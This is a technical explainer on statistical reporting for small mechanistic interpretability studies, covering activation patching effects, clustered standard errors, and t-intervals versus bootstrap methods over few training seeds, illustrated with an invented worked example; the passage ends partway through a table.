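# Statistical reporting in small mechanistic interpretability studies: seed-level intervals, corrections for many tests, and separate results for correct and incorrect cases

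## What does a small interpretability study measure, and what is uncertain about it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, try to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. They usually study language models, which are networks that take in a text and give a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce these scores, each layer of the model computes lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. In an interpretability study, researchers read or change these activations and report how much some part of the model matters for some behaviour.

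Many mechanistic interpretability studies are small. They test a few dozen candidate components in one or a few trained models, using a few hundred prompts. Statistical reporting here means stating which quantity a number estimates, how far off the number could be, and which models and prompts it covers. Such reporting is not yet common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) observe that researchers who search for circuits (subsets of a model's components and connections, proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour) seldom report uncertainty estimates for their findings.

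### Causal studies and representation studies

Causal studies intervene on the model. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. In ablation, a related method, the researcher overwrites an activation to delete the information in it, for example with zeros or with the activation's average over a dataset. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat patching as one type of ablation and list six choices that define an ablation method, including the replacement value, the token positions and the direction of the intervention. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

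Representation studies look for structure in a model's computation without changing it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the activations at one layer. A similarity measure scores how alike two sets of activations are, such as those of two models given the same sentences. Other studies measure attention, the weights that a component called an attention head places on earlier tokens. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how strongly each head attends to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. Each size had nine versions trained from different seeds, the random numbers that set a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The behaviour emerged at about 1,000 training steps across the models, but the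 position of the heads that showed it varied considerably more between seeds than the timing did.

Trott notes that an attention pattern does not by itself establish what a head does. A successful probe doesn't establish this either, since an activation can contain information that the model never uses. Patching avoids this problem, which is why the worked example below is causal.

### One patching measurement

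*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" as an illustration. The correct answer is "Paris". A second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", has the same form, but its answer is "Rome". The researcher chooses a site, the place where one intervention or measurement happens. In this example, the site is the residual stream at the third layer, on the last token of the landmark's name. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, with one list of numbers per token. The measurement takes three runs.

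1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save the activation at the site.
2. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt without interfering, and record the scores, or logits, for "Paris" and "Rome". This is the unpatched run.
3. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt again, overwrite the activation at the site with the saved one, let the later layers carry on from there, and record the two scores once more.

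The logit difference is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. Suppose "Paris" gets 14.0 and "Rome" 11.0 in the unpatched run, and 13.7 and 11.2 in the patched one. The logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.5. The effect is the drop:

$$\text{effect} = \text{LD}_{\text{unpatched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{patched}} = 3.0 - 2.5 = 0.5$$

A positive effect means that the site supports the correct answer, and a negative effect means that it works against that answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it can reveal components with negative effects, which a change in the probability of the correct answer may miss.

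Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction noising, because it patches an activation from a "corrupted" prompt into the run on the "clean" one. Denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupted run to test what restores the behaviour. The two methods can implicate different components. If the behaviour needs two components at once, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough by itself, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect.

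Published effects also differ in sign and scale. Méloux and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. Zhang and Nanda work in the denoising direction and divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips the resulting fraction to the range from 0 to 1.

| Definition | Run that receives the patch | Score | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
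| As above | Clean | unpatched − patched | Positive: the site supports the correct answer |
| Méloux and colleagues | Clean | patched − unpatched | Negative: the site supports the correct answer |
| Zhang and Nanda | Corrupted | (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) | 0: nothing restored; 1: fully restored |
| Asiaee | Corrupted | The same fraction, clipped to 0–1 | As above, but a harmful patch scores 0 |

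An effect reported only as "0.40" could mean that the logit difference fell by 0.40 or that 40 percent of a lost behaviour was recovered.

### From one measurement to a study

The following study and its numbers are invented. A research group trains a small model five times, each with a different seed. In each of the five models, it patches the residual stream at 12 sites (6 layers by 2 token positions) on the same 200 prompts. Without patching, each model answers 160 of the 200 prompts correctly. This gives 5 × 12 × 200 = 12,000 patching effects.

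Write $e_{s,j,i}$ for the effect in the model with seed $s$, at site $j$, on prompt $i$. Averaging over prompts gives one number per seed and site, and averaging those over seeds gives one number per site:

$$\bar e_{s,j} = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200} e_{s,j,i} \qquad\qquad \bar e_{j} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bar e_{s,j}$$

The group could also average over the 12 sites, which would give the average effect of patching a site picked at random from the grid. That average is valid, but the group keeps the sites separate because it is a poor guide to where in the model the behaviour is located.

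At one site the five seed means are 0.30, 0.50, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.40. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so on a prompt with exactly this effect, the patch reduces the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about a third ($e^{-0.40} \approx 0.67$).

### Estimand, standard error, confidence interval, p-value

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study claims to estimate, including which models and prompts it averages over. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative method, recommends stating this quantity precisely, outside any statistical model, and giving it as much care as the estimation itself. Here, 0.40 fits more than one estimand. It could be the mean effect in these five models on these 200 prompts, in which case it has no uncertainty. It could also be an estimate, from a small sample, of the mean effect over every model that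 the same training recipe could produce, on every prompt of the same type. Most readers will assume something like the second.

Asiaee defines the estimand of a patching study as an expected score over a stated distribution of prompts and a stated distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes what the study measures. In one of his experiments, on a small image classifier, he kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer and checked how often the reduced network agreed with the full one while he swapped in activations from other images. The same two networks agreed 99.0 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but 68.9 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. The choice of corrupted input also matters. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, Zhang and Nanda found peak effects two to five times higher when they corrupted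 the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in a different subject. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that patching results apply to the prompts used and don't establish how the model behaves on others.

The network in Asiaee's formula is fixed, so an interval for his estimand covers new prompts and new interventions but not a retrained model. To generalise over training, a study has to add the training seed to its estimand.

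The standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if the group repeated the whole study with fresh samples. For a mean of $n$ independent values, it is usually estimated as their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The five seed means have a standard deviation of 0.158, which gives a standard error of 0.158/√5, or about 0.07.

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing the true value 95 percent of the time, if its assumptions hold. The percentage describes the procedure, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a single published interval either contains the true value or does not. The paper also gives a more practical reading of the interval as the range of effect sizes that are relatively compatible with the data,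 given the assumptions. For large samples, the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, but with five seeds that rule gives too narrow a range.

The p-value comes from testing the hypothesis that the mean effect over all training seeds is zero. The group computes a test statistic that measures how far the data lie from this hypothesis, for example the mean divided by its standard error (0.40/0.07 ≈ 5.7). The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were correct.

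People often read far more into a p-value than it measures. A p-value of 0.01 for some site does not mean that the hypothesis of no effect has a 1 percent chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that hypothesis. Nor does it mean there is a 1 percent chance that luck alone produced the result. The American Statistical Association included both warnings in a statement of six principles, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reprinted. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect, since with enough data even a trivial drop in the logit difference will have a tiny p-value. And a large p-value does not show that an effect is zero, especially in a small study, where noise can hide even a substantial effect.

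Training does little to prevent these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including researchers. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2 percent recognised all six as false. Intervals still seem safer than significance tests. Among Australian students, 39 percent took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13 percent when they saw an interval.

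### What "0.40" leaves open

For a fixed network, prompt and intervention, patching gives a deterministic output, as Asiaee notes. An interpretability researcher may therefore object that these statistical methods were built for noisy measurements and patching is not noisy. The objection has some merit, but results can still vary when the analysis includes fitted parts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that re-running one configuration with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor changed several detection scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper traces the change to the fitted parts.

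When a measurement requires no fitting, the result for one model and one prompt is exact, but only for that model and prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed effects in GPT-2 small without approximation and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. More precise measurement would not reduce that spread, because the effects differ from prompt to prompt. In the invented study, they also vary between models, from 0.20 to 0.60.

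Now suppose the group's abstract contains the sentence "patching this site changes the logit difference by 0.40" and nothing more.

A reader cannot tell whether the result would hold for another trained model. If the group had trained only one model, it might have reported 0.20 or 0.60, depending on the seed. Five seeds are better, but the mean alone does not show whether they agreed, since one model at 2.00 and four at zero would also average 0.40. The standard error of 0.07 describes the uncertainty of the mean. The result for a sixth model would vary more widely around that mean, with a standard deviation nearer 0.16. Trott distinguishes between describing one model instance and generalising to a population of them. Either aim is reasonable, provided the abstract makes clear which one the group has.

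The sentence also doesn't show whether the site stands out among the 12. If the group chose it because its mean was the largest, 0.40 is probably too high, since the largest of 12 noisy estimates is usually large partly by chance. Asiaee warns that uncorrected intervals are optimistic when a researcher scans many components and reports the best-looking one, and Greenland and colleagues list the absence of such selection as an assumption behind every p-value. Readers also need the other 11 means to judge whether the effect is specific to this site, which it hardly is if they are all around 0.35 rather than near zero.

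Finally, each model gets 40 of the 200 prompts wrong, and the average includes those 40. An average effect of 0.40 could come from an effect of 0.50 on the correct prompts and zero on the others (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40), or from an effect of 0.40 on both. If the effect vanishes on the errors, the site may belong to a mechanism that is inactive when the model fails. If it persists, the failure probably arises somewhere else. The share of errors can be much larger. On the 145 pairs of factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda assembled, GPT-2 XL had an average accuracy of 49.0 percent, so a mean over all of them would mix successes and failures almost equally.

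## What counts as one independent observation?

The invented study has 1,000 patching effects at the site where the mean effect was 0.40, one for each of 200 prompts in each of 5 models. Suppose these effects have a standard deviation of 0.62. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.02, less than a third of the 0.07 calculated from the five seed means. The 0.02 is far too small for a claim about newly trained models, because the calculation treats the 1,000 effects as independent.

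Two observations are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. The 1,000 effects are not independent, because a model that shows a large effect on one prompt will probably show large effects on others, and a prompt that has a large effect in one model will probably have a large effect in the other models.

A cluster is a group of measurements that are not independent of one another, and interpretability data contain many kinds. Neighbouring tokens in a response have similar activations. Variants of one template, such as the same sentence with different names filled in, share much of their wording and difficulty. Repeated generations from one prompt share everything except the random choices during sampling.

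### How clusters shrink an interval

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a correction from the social sciences to language model evaluations. Write $x_{c,i}$ for measurement $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar x$ for the overall mean, $n$ for the total number of measurements and SE for the ordinary standard error. The clustered standard error adds up how far members of the same cluster deviate from the mean together:

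$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(x_{c,i}-\bar x)(x_{c,j}-\bar x)$$

If the members of a cluster are unrelated, the ordinary standard error is about right. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. When every cluster has $m$ members and any two members of the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. Suppose 200 prompts came from 20 templates with 10 variants each, and variants of the same template correlated at 0.5. The factor would be √5.5, or about 2.3, and the 200 prompts would give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

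Miller found that the effect of correcting for clustering varied widely across real evaluations of Anthropic models. The correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each maths question into many languages, and by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The effect therefore has to be measured, because a dataset's design alone does not show how large it is.

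Repeated generations raise a slightly different problem. If a model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of its mean score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{variance within a question}}{K}\right)$$

Generating more answers per question reduces only the variance that comes from sampling text. In Miller's worked example, where scores are right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites the threefold correction as an effect of repeated sampling, but Miller measured it on questions that share a passage. A patching study that reads logits directly has no variance from generation, because it samples no text.

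Whether generations count as independent also depends on what is being estimated. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, accepts that fresh completions of one prompt may be independent draws from a model's outputs. But they are not equivalent to answers from different human participants, because one set of trained weights produced them all. A thousand completions can give a precise estimate of how one model responds to one prompt while containing almost no information about other models.

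### Tokens that identify their own response

Clusters can also inflate the accuracy of a probe. One interpretability researcher demonstrated this with R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The model answered 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the researcher recorded the residual stream at layer 10 for every token of its responses, which gave a dataset of more than 10,000 examples. A classifier then had to identify which of the 50 responses a token came from, so guessing would be right about 2 percent of the time.

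The researcher used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the examples into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. A simple logistic regression was right more than 90 percent of the time. The researcher suspected an error because the figure was so high, but a random forest, a different type of classifier, still reached 65 percent.

Suppose a group trains a probe to predict, from a model's activations midway through a response, whether the final answer will be wrong. All tokens in a response have the same label, right or wrong. Splitting the tokens at random puts some from every response in both the training and the test data. The probe can then score well by identifying which response a token came from and applying the label it learned for that response, without finding anything about correctness that would carry over to a new response.

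The remedy is to put every token of a response on the same side of the split, as in group k-fold cross-validation. The probe is then tested fairly, on responses it wasn't trained on, but it may still learn features peculiar to the training responses. Using more tokens per response can make this problem worse. In a similar case, the same researcher kept only one token per response.

### Averaging, splitting and resampling by cluster

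When estimating an effect or a correlation, the simplest remedy is to average within each cluster. The same researcher and colleagues took 20 responses in which a model reasoned step by step, and for each one built two matrices of how strongly its sentences influenced one another. One matrix used changes in the model's logits and the other used the text the model produced. Each had between 1,000 and 40,000 entries, and the researchers expected the two to correlate.

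Pooling all the entries would have given more than 100,000 data points and a tiny p-value, however little the responses agreed. If the matrices correlated positively in 11 responses and negatively in 9, for example, the pooled test would treat this like 110,000 points against 90,000, even though chance would produce at least 11 positives 41 percent of the time. Pooling can also create a correlation from differences between responses, if some have higher values than others in both matrices. The team instead computed one correlation per response, then reported the average and the number that were positive, 18 of 20. If each sign were a coin flip, 18 or more would be positive about once in 5,000 tries. A multilevel regression, which explicitly models how entries are grouped by response, would be more rigorous, but the researcher judged that fewer readers would follow it.

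When a plain average does not suit the analysis, a group can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing a result on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. The bootstrap should draw whole clusters. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, computed intervals both over trials and over clusters, and the difference is large. They added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations at one of ten token positions and asked the model which position had changed. In one experiment, they patched one group of attention heads with outputs from a run with the vector at one position, and a second group with outputs from a run with the vector at another. The table shows how often each model named the second group's position.

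| Model | Rate | Interval over 1.62 million trials | Interval over ten positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 37.9–38.1% | 32.3–42.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 37.7–37.9% | 35.4–39.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 40.0–40.1% | 31.0–47.4% |

The first interval is a Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, which assumes that every trial is independent. For the second, Zou and colleagues resampled the first group's ten positions with replacement, keeping all the trials for each position together. For Gemma, the second interval is roughly a hundred times as wide as the first. Their conclusion still holds, because even by the second interval the models named the first group's position at most 10.3 percent of the time.

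The paper calls the wider intervals deliberately conservative, and they are more conservative than the Wilson intervals. But the ten positions are the only ones in the task, so they are hardly a sample from a larger population. The bootstrap shows how much the result varies across positions while keeping the 100 concepts and 30 prompts fixed. An interval for new concepts or prompts would require resampling the concepts or prompts.

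When the researchers add no vector, neither the concept nor the position can affect the answer, so repeating the run for every combination would only duplicate results. They therefore count 30 prompts for each of six ways of labelling the positions, or 180 in total. Qwen correctly reported no change in 89.4 percent of these, with an interval from 84.1 to 93.1. Even 180 overstates the number of independent observations, because the six labellings reuse the same 30 lists of words.

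The samples in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) are clustered by model copy, prompt and question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The team used 20 copies of a model, each fine-tuned to keep a different word secret, and asked an oracle to name the word. They used 100 prompts per copy and 3 oracle questions per prompt, which gave 6,000 samples for each method of estimating the oracle's confidence.

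The paper's main intervals treat the 6,000 samples as independent, although all 300 samples for a word come from the same fine-tuned copy, and accuracy differed tenfold between some words. The paper therefore repeats the comparison of methods with two kinds of resampling. One draws the 20 words with replacement, keeping all 300 samples for each, and the other draws words, prompts and questions together. Across four oracles, each of seven comparisons between methods came out the same way in at least 99.8 percent of the resamples by word and at least 98.0 percent of the joint ones. This is good evidence for the ranking of the methods, but the published intervals for individual scores still assume independent samples and are probably too narrow for a claim about new words.

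In the same study, Torrielli and colleagues fitted a correction that rescales an oracle's confidence to match how often it is right. When they split the samples at random, the correction appeared to cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.018 for one method on Qwen3-8B. When they instead split by cluster, fitting the correction on ten words and testing it on the other ten, the gap fell only from 0.172 to 0.128.

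### When every seed sees the same prompts

The invented study has two overlapping kinds of cluster, since each effect belongs to one model and to one prompt. At a single site, write the effect in the model with seed $s$ on prompt $i$ as

$$e_{s,i} = \mu + a_s + b_i + \varepsilon_{s,i}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all models and prompts, $a_s$ is how far this model's average lies from it, $b_i$ is how far this prompt's average lies from it, and $\varepsilon_{s,i}$ is the remainder. If these parts are independent, with variances $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{res}}$, the mean over $S$ seeds and $P$ prompts has variance

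$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{S \times P}$$

The seed term reflects differences between trained models. Each model contributes one draw of $a_s$, shared by all its prompts, so only adding more models can average it out. The prompt term reflects that some prompts have larger or smaller effects in every model, and averaging over more prompts reduces it. The residual term reflects unusual responses of particular models to particular prompts. It isn't measurement noise, because patching without fitted parts is deterministic.

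Suppose that the three variances are 0.024, 0.16 and 0.20 (also invented, and consistent with the seed means given earlier).

| Term | 5 seeds, 200 prompts | 5 seeds, 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| Prompt | 0.0008 | 0.000008 |
| Residual | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.076 | 0.069 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely changes the standard error, because the seed term in the variance stays the same. With five seeds, no number of prompts can bring the standard error below √0.0048, or about 0.069.

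The table also explains the earlier figure of 0.07. The spread of the five seed means includes the seed and residual terms but not the prompt term, because all five models saw the same prompts. If those prompts happen to have unusually large effects, all five means rise together without changing their spread. The 0.07 therefore applies to new models on the same 200 prompts. For new models on new prompts, the figure is 0.076. To estimate this second figure, the group can divide the variance of the seed means by 5, add the variance of the 200 prompt means divided by 200, and subtract the residual variance divided by 1,000, because the first two steps count it twice.

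In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) derived the general formula for tables with missing cells, such as film ratings, where each customer has rated only some films. He showed that a naive bootstrap, which draws single cells, captures almost none of the row and column terms. In the invented study, it would understate the seed term by a factor of 250. His alternative draws rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they meet, which is also how Torrielli and colleagues drew their joint resamples. This method slightly overstates the variance in large tables, and Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap can be exact for this problem. With only five seeds the table is very small, so the usual choice is a t-interval over the seed means.

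### What each resampling unit licenses

An interval covers new cases only of the kind that the group resampled.

| Unit resampled | Claim the interval supports |
|---|---|
| Generations | More answers to the same prompts from the same model |
| Prompts | New prompts of the same type, in the same model |
| Templates, with all their variants | New templates of the same type |
| Concepts, with all their trials | New concepts, with the same prompts |
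| Training seeds | New models from the same recipe, on the same prompts |
| Seeds and prompts together | New models from the same recipe, on new prompts |

The choice of what counts as an independent observation can decide whether a result looks convincing. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 versions of BERT, an older Google language model, with different seeds. They compared two ways of using sentences with swapped pronouns to reduce gender bias, either continuing to train existing models on them or training new models from scratch. Their bias score, a correlation computed over 60 occupations, was lower for the models trained from scratch (0.192 against 0.256). The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The evidence is therefore strong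 that models trained with new seeds would show the difference on these 60 occupations, but weak that they would show it on other occupations.

Sellam and colleagues also trained five classifiers on top of each BERT model, each with a different analysis seed, which fixes random choices made after the model itself is trained. They averaged over those five before comparing models. Five classifiers on one model still count as one observation when comparing models, so a paper that reports "five seeds" should specify whether they are analysis seeds or seeds for training the model.

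A study of a single model cannot estimate the seed term. With the variances above, a group that had trained one model could report a standard error of 0.04 over its 200 prompts. The same mean would have a standard error of 0.16 as an estimate for the training recipe, but the group could not work this out from its data. The smaller standard error is correct if the paper claims only to describe that model.

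Resampling also assumes that the units resemble a random draw from the population in the claim. Twenty templates written by one researcher may be more alike than templates written by other people, and bootstrapping cannot correct for that. Seeds also do not represent models in general. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. He studied different seeds of four Pythia sizes, all trained on the same data, and describes them as arguably the simplest possible population. A claim about larger models or models trained on different data needs evidence from such models, or an argument for why the mechanism should carry over.

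To average over seeds, the group also has to decide which sites in different models correspond. As Trott points out, the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one model has no special relation to the third head in another. A study of heads would have to match them by what they do before averaging. The invented group patches the residual stream at a given layer and token, which is at least the same stage of the computation in all five models, though a behaviour may still arise a layer earlier in one model than in another.

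## How should an interval be computed from only a few seeds?

The invented study has five independent observations for a claim about newly trained models. At its best site, these are the seed means 0.30, 0.50, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.40. Five values are enough to compute an interval, but some methods that work well on hundreds of prompts work badly with only five values.

### Training seeds, analysis seeds and single checkpoints

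Researchers should first check that their seeds are training seeds. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), for example, uses analysis seeds. The study looks for groups of attention heads that work together and, as a control, ablates randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer. It first chose these heads with one seed, then repeated the control with eight more. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.40 percentage points, so the original seed was representative. In Pythia 1B, the control had a large effect that depended mainly on the seed. The paper therefore recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large effect or one of unexpected sign. All the runs on Pythia 1B used the same trained weights, so even perfect agreement among them would not show whether a retrained model would give the same result.

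Many interpretability studies have only one released checkpoint, or saved set of trained weights. Sellam and colleagues distinguish a checkpoint from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data and weight initialisation. With one checkpoint, an interval over prompts covers only that checkpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI researchers should study how models develop during training, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in a model trained from another seed. If they don't know, their abstract should name GPT-2 small as the subject of the claim.

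Researchers can sometimes check a single-seed result on other released seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined attention heads that may help a model tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, mainly in one version each of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. It then repeated the analysis on the nine released seeds of Pythia-14M, at 154 points in training. This tests whether the Pythia-14M results hold across training runs, but the Pythia-410M results still come from a single run.

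An older study shows how far one checkpoint can be from the average. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much simple word counts in the training data affect a model's answers to prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in [MASK]". It uses the original BERT-base and the 25 MultiBERTs, the retrained versions released by Sellam and colleagues. The effects below are in percentage points.

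| What appeared in the training data | BERT-base | 25 MultiBERTs, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence | 2.95 | 3.73 ± 1.18 |
| The answer, most often with this phrasing | 12.42 | 9.12 ± 1.16 |
| The answer, most often with this subject | 18.54 | 17.83 ± 0.58 |

A study of BERT-base alone would have reported 12.42 for the phrasing effect, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the average of the retrained models. The seed may not explain the whole gap, because Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the original training exactly. All three effects are positive either way, so a study of BERT-base alone would have found the right direction but estimated the size poorly.

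The "±" also needs to be defined. Here it is the standard deviation, 1.16, which measures how much the 25 models differ. The standard error of their mean is a fifth of that (1.16/√25 ≈ 0.23), so a reader who confused the two would misjudge the precision of the mean by a factor of five.

### The t-interval

For the mean over $S$ training seeds, the 95 percent t-interval is

$$\bar e_j \pm t_{S-1}\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{S}}$$

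where $s$ is the standard deviation of the seed means and $t_{S-1}$ is a critical value from the t-distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. At the group's best site, the standard deviation of 0.158 gives a standard error of 0.071, and the critical value for four degrees of freedom is 2.776. The margin is 2.776 × 0.071 = 0.20, so the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.60.

The matching test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0048. The ends of the interval equal the smallest and largest seed means only by coincidence.

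With a large sample, the critical value would be 1.96. It is higher here because the group must estimate the standard deviation from the same five values, and that estimate is imprecise. If the seed means follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.09 to 0.45. A sample that happens to have a small spread would give a misleadingly narrow interval, and the larger critical value compensates for this.

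The interval from 0.20 to 0.60 is for the mean effect across models trained with this recipe, measured on the same 200 prompts. To cover new prompts as well, the group can use the standard error of 0.076 from the variance formula, which gives about 0.19 to 0.61. The interval for a single new model is much wider, from −0.08 to 0.88, with a margin of $2.776 \times 0.158 \times \sqrt{1+1/5}$, or 0.48. The group can therefore claim that its recipe produces a positive effect on average, but not that the next model will have one.

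All of these figures assume that seed means are roughly normal, and five values are too few to check that. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, notes that real populations are never exactly normal, but statisticians keep using the t-interval because its extra width helps in practice. The interval is less accurate for skewed data. For an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, Hesterberg finds that it needs about 5,000 observations to bring the error rate on each side between 2.25 and 2.75 percent, close to the intended 2.5 percent.

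Trott cites evidence that mechanisms and behaviours can also have a bimodal distribution across seeds, with models clustering around two different outcomes. Suppose that one training run in five never develops the mechanism. A study with five seeds would then have a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of including only models that have it. Its interval could be narrow and well away from zero, and the researchers could not tell from the five values that some runs lack the mechanism.

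### Why a bootstrap over five seeds is too narrow

A percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95 percent of the resampled means and seems not to assume normality. Five seeds allow only 126 distinct resamples, ignoring order, so 100,000 resamples mostly repeat the same ones. Using every possible draw gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.52, which is 0.24 wide, compared with 0.39 for the t-interval.

Hesterberg traces the shortfall to two causes. The bootstrap treats the five seeds as if they were the whole population, so it divides the squared deviations by five instead of four. This shrinks the standard error by a factor of √(4/5), or 0.894. It also makes no allowance for the poorly estimated spread, which is like using 1.96 in place of 2.776, a factor of 0.706. Together they give an interval about 63 percent as wide as the t-interval. (In the invented data the figure is 61 percent, because the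 resampled averages can only move in steps of 0.02.)

For normal data, an interval with both faults contains the true mean about 85 percent of the time with five seeds and 75 percent with three. Actual percentile intervals do slightly worse because their ends also respond to chance skewness in the sample. According to Hesterberg, the t-interval is more accurate than the percentile interval up to a sample size of 34, even for exponential data. Researchers often choose the bootstrap because their sample is small and a classical formula seems risky, which Hesterberg calls backward.

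A better version, the bootstrap-t, computes the ratio used in the t-test for each resample, subtracting the original mean from the resampled mean and dividing by that resample's own standard error. The distribution of these ratios replaces the t-distribution. In the invented study this gives 0.17 to 0.63, slightly wider than the t-interval. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes simulations with 3 to 20 observations in which the method came close to 95 percent coverage for six of seven distributions. For the seventh, the heavily skewed lognormal, coverage was only about 90 percent with 20 observations.

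The bootstrap-t fails with three distinct seed values because three of the 27 possible resamples repeat one seed three times. Those resamples have a standard error of zero, and dividing by it makes the interval infinite in both directions. The t-interval is the simplest default for a mean over a few seeds.

### The sign-flip test needs six seeds

A sign-flip test replaces the assumption of normality with a weaker one. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, used it to test whether extra text in a prompt shifts a model's choices when the text gives no reason to change them. Their independent units were tasks, and most of their tests on everyday decisions had 24 tasks. They took the effect for each task, reversed the signs in every possible combination and recomputed the total each time. The two-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as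 far from zero as the observed total. They included the observed combination, so the p-value could never be zero.

The test assumes that, if there were no effect, reversing the sign of any of the values would not change their joint distribution. This holds for independent values whose distributions are symmetric around zero, whatever their shape otherwise.

Five seeds give only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, compared with more than 16 million for 24 tasks. All five seed means in the invented study are positive, so only the observed combination and its exact reverse have totals that far from zero, and the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. This is the smallest two-sided p-value that five seeds can give, and it would be the same if every seed mean were a hundred times larger. A sixth positive seed would lower it to 2/64, or 0.031. Reaching significance after correcting for the 12 sites would require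 even more seeds.

With five seeds, a one-sided test would give a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. The one-sided test is legitimate if the group predicted the direction before seeing the data. It is harder to justify in a scan of many sites, where a negative effect would also have been worth reporting.

The t-test gave a p-value of 0.0048 for the same five numbers. Its p-value can be much smaller because the test assumes a normal distribution and so uses the size of the effects relative to their spread. Without that assumption, the only evidence is that all five effects have the same sign, which is modest evidence. For the same reason, five seeds cannot give a 95 percent interval that holds for every distribution. The range from the smallest to the largest seed mean is a 93.75 percent interval for the median, because five independent values all fall on the same side of the median with probability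 2/32.

| Training seeds | Critical value for the t-interval | Margin, in standard deviations between seeds | Coverage with both bootstrap faults | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p-value |
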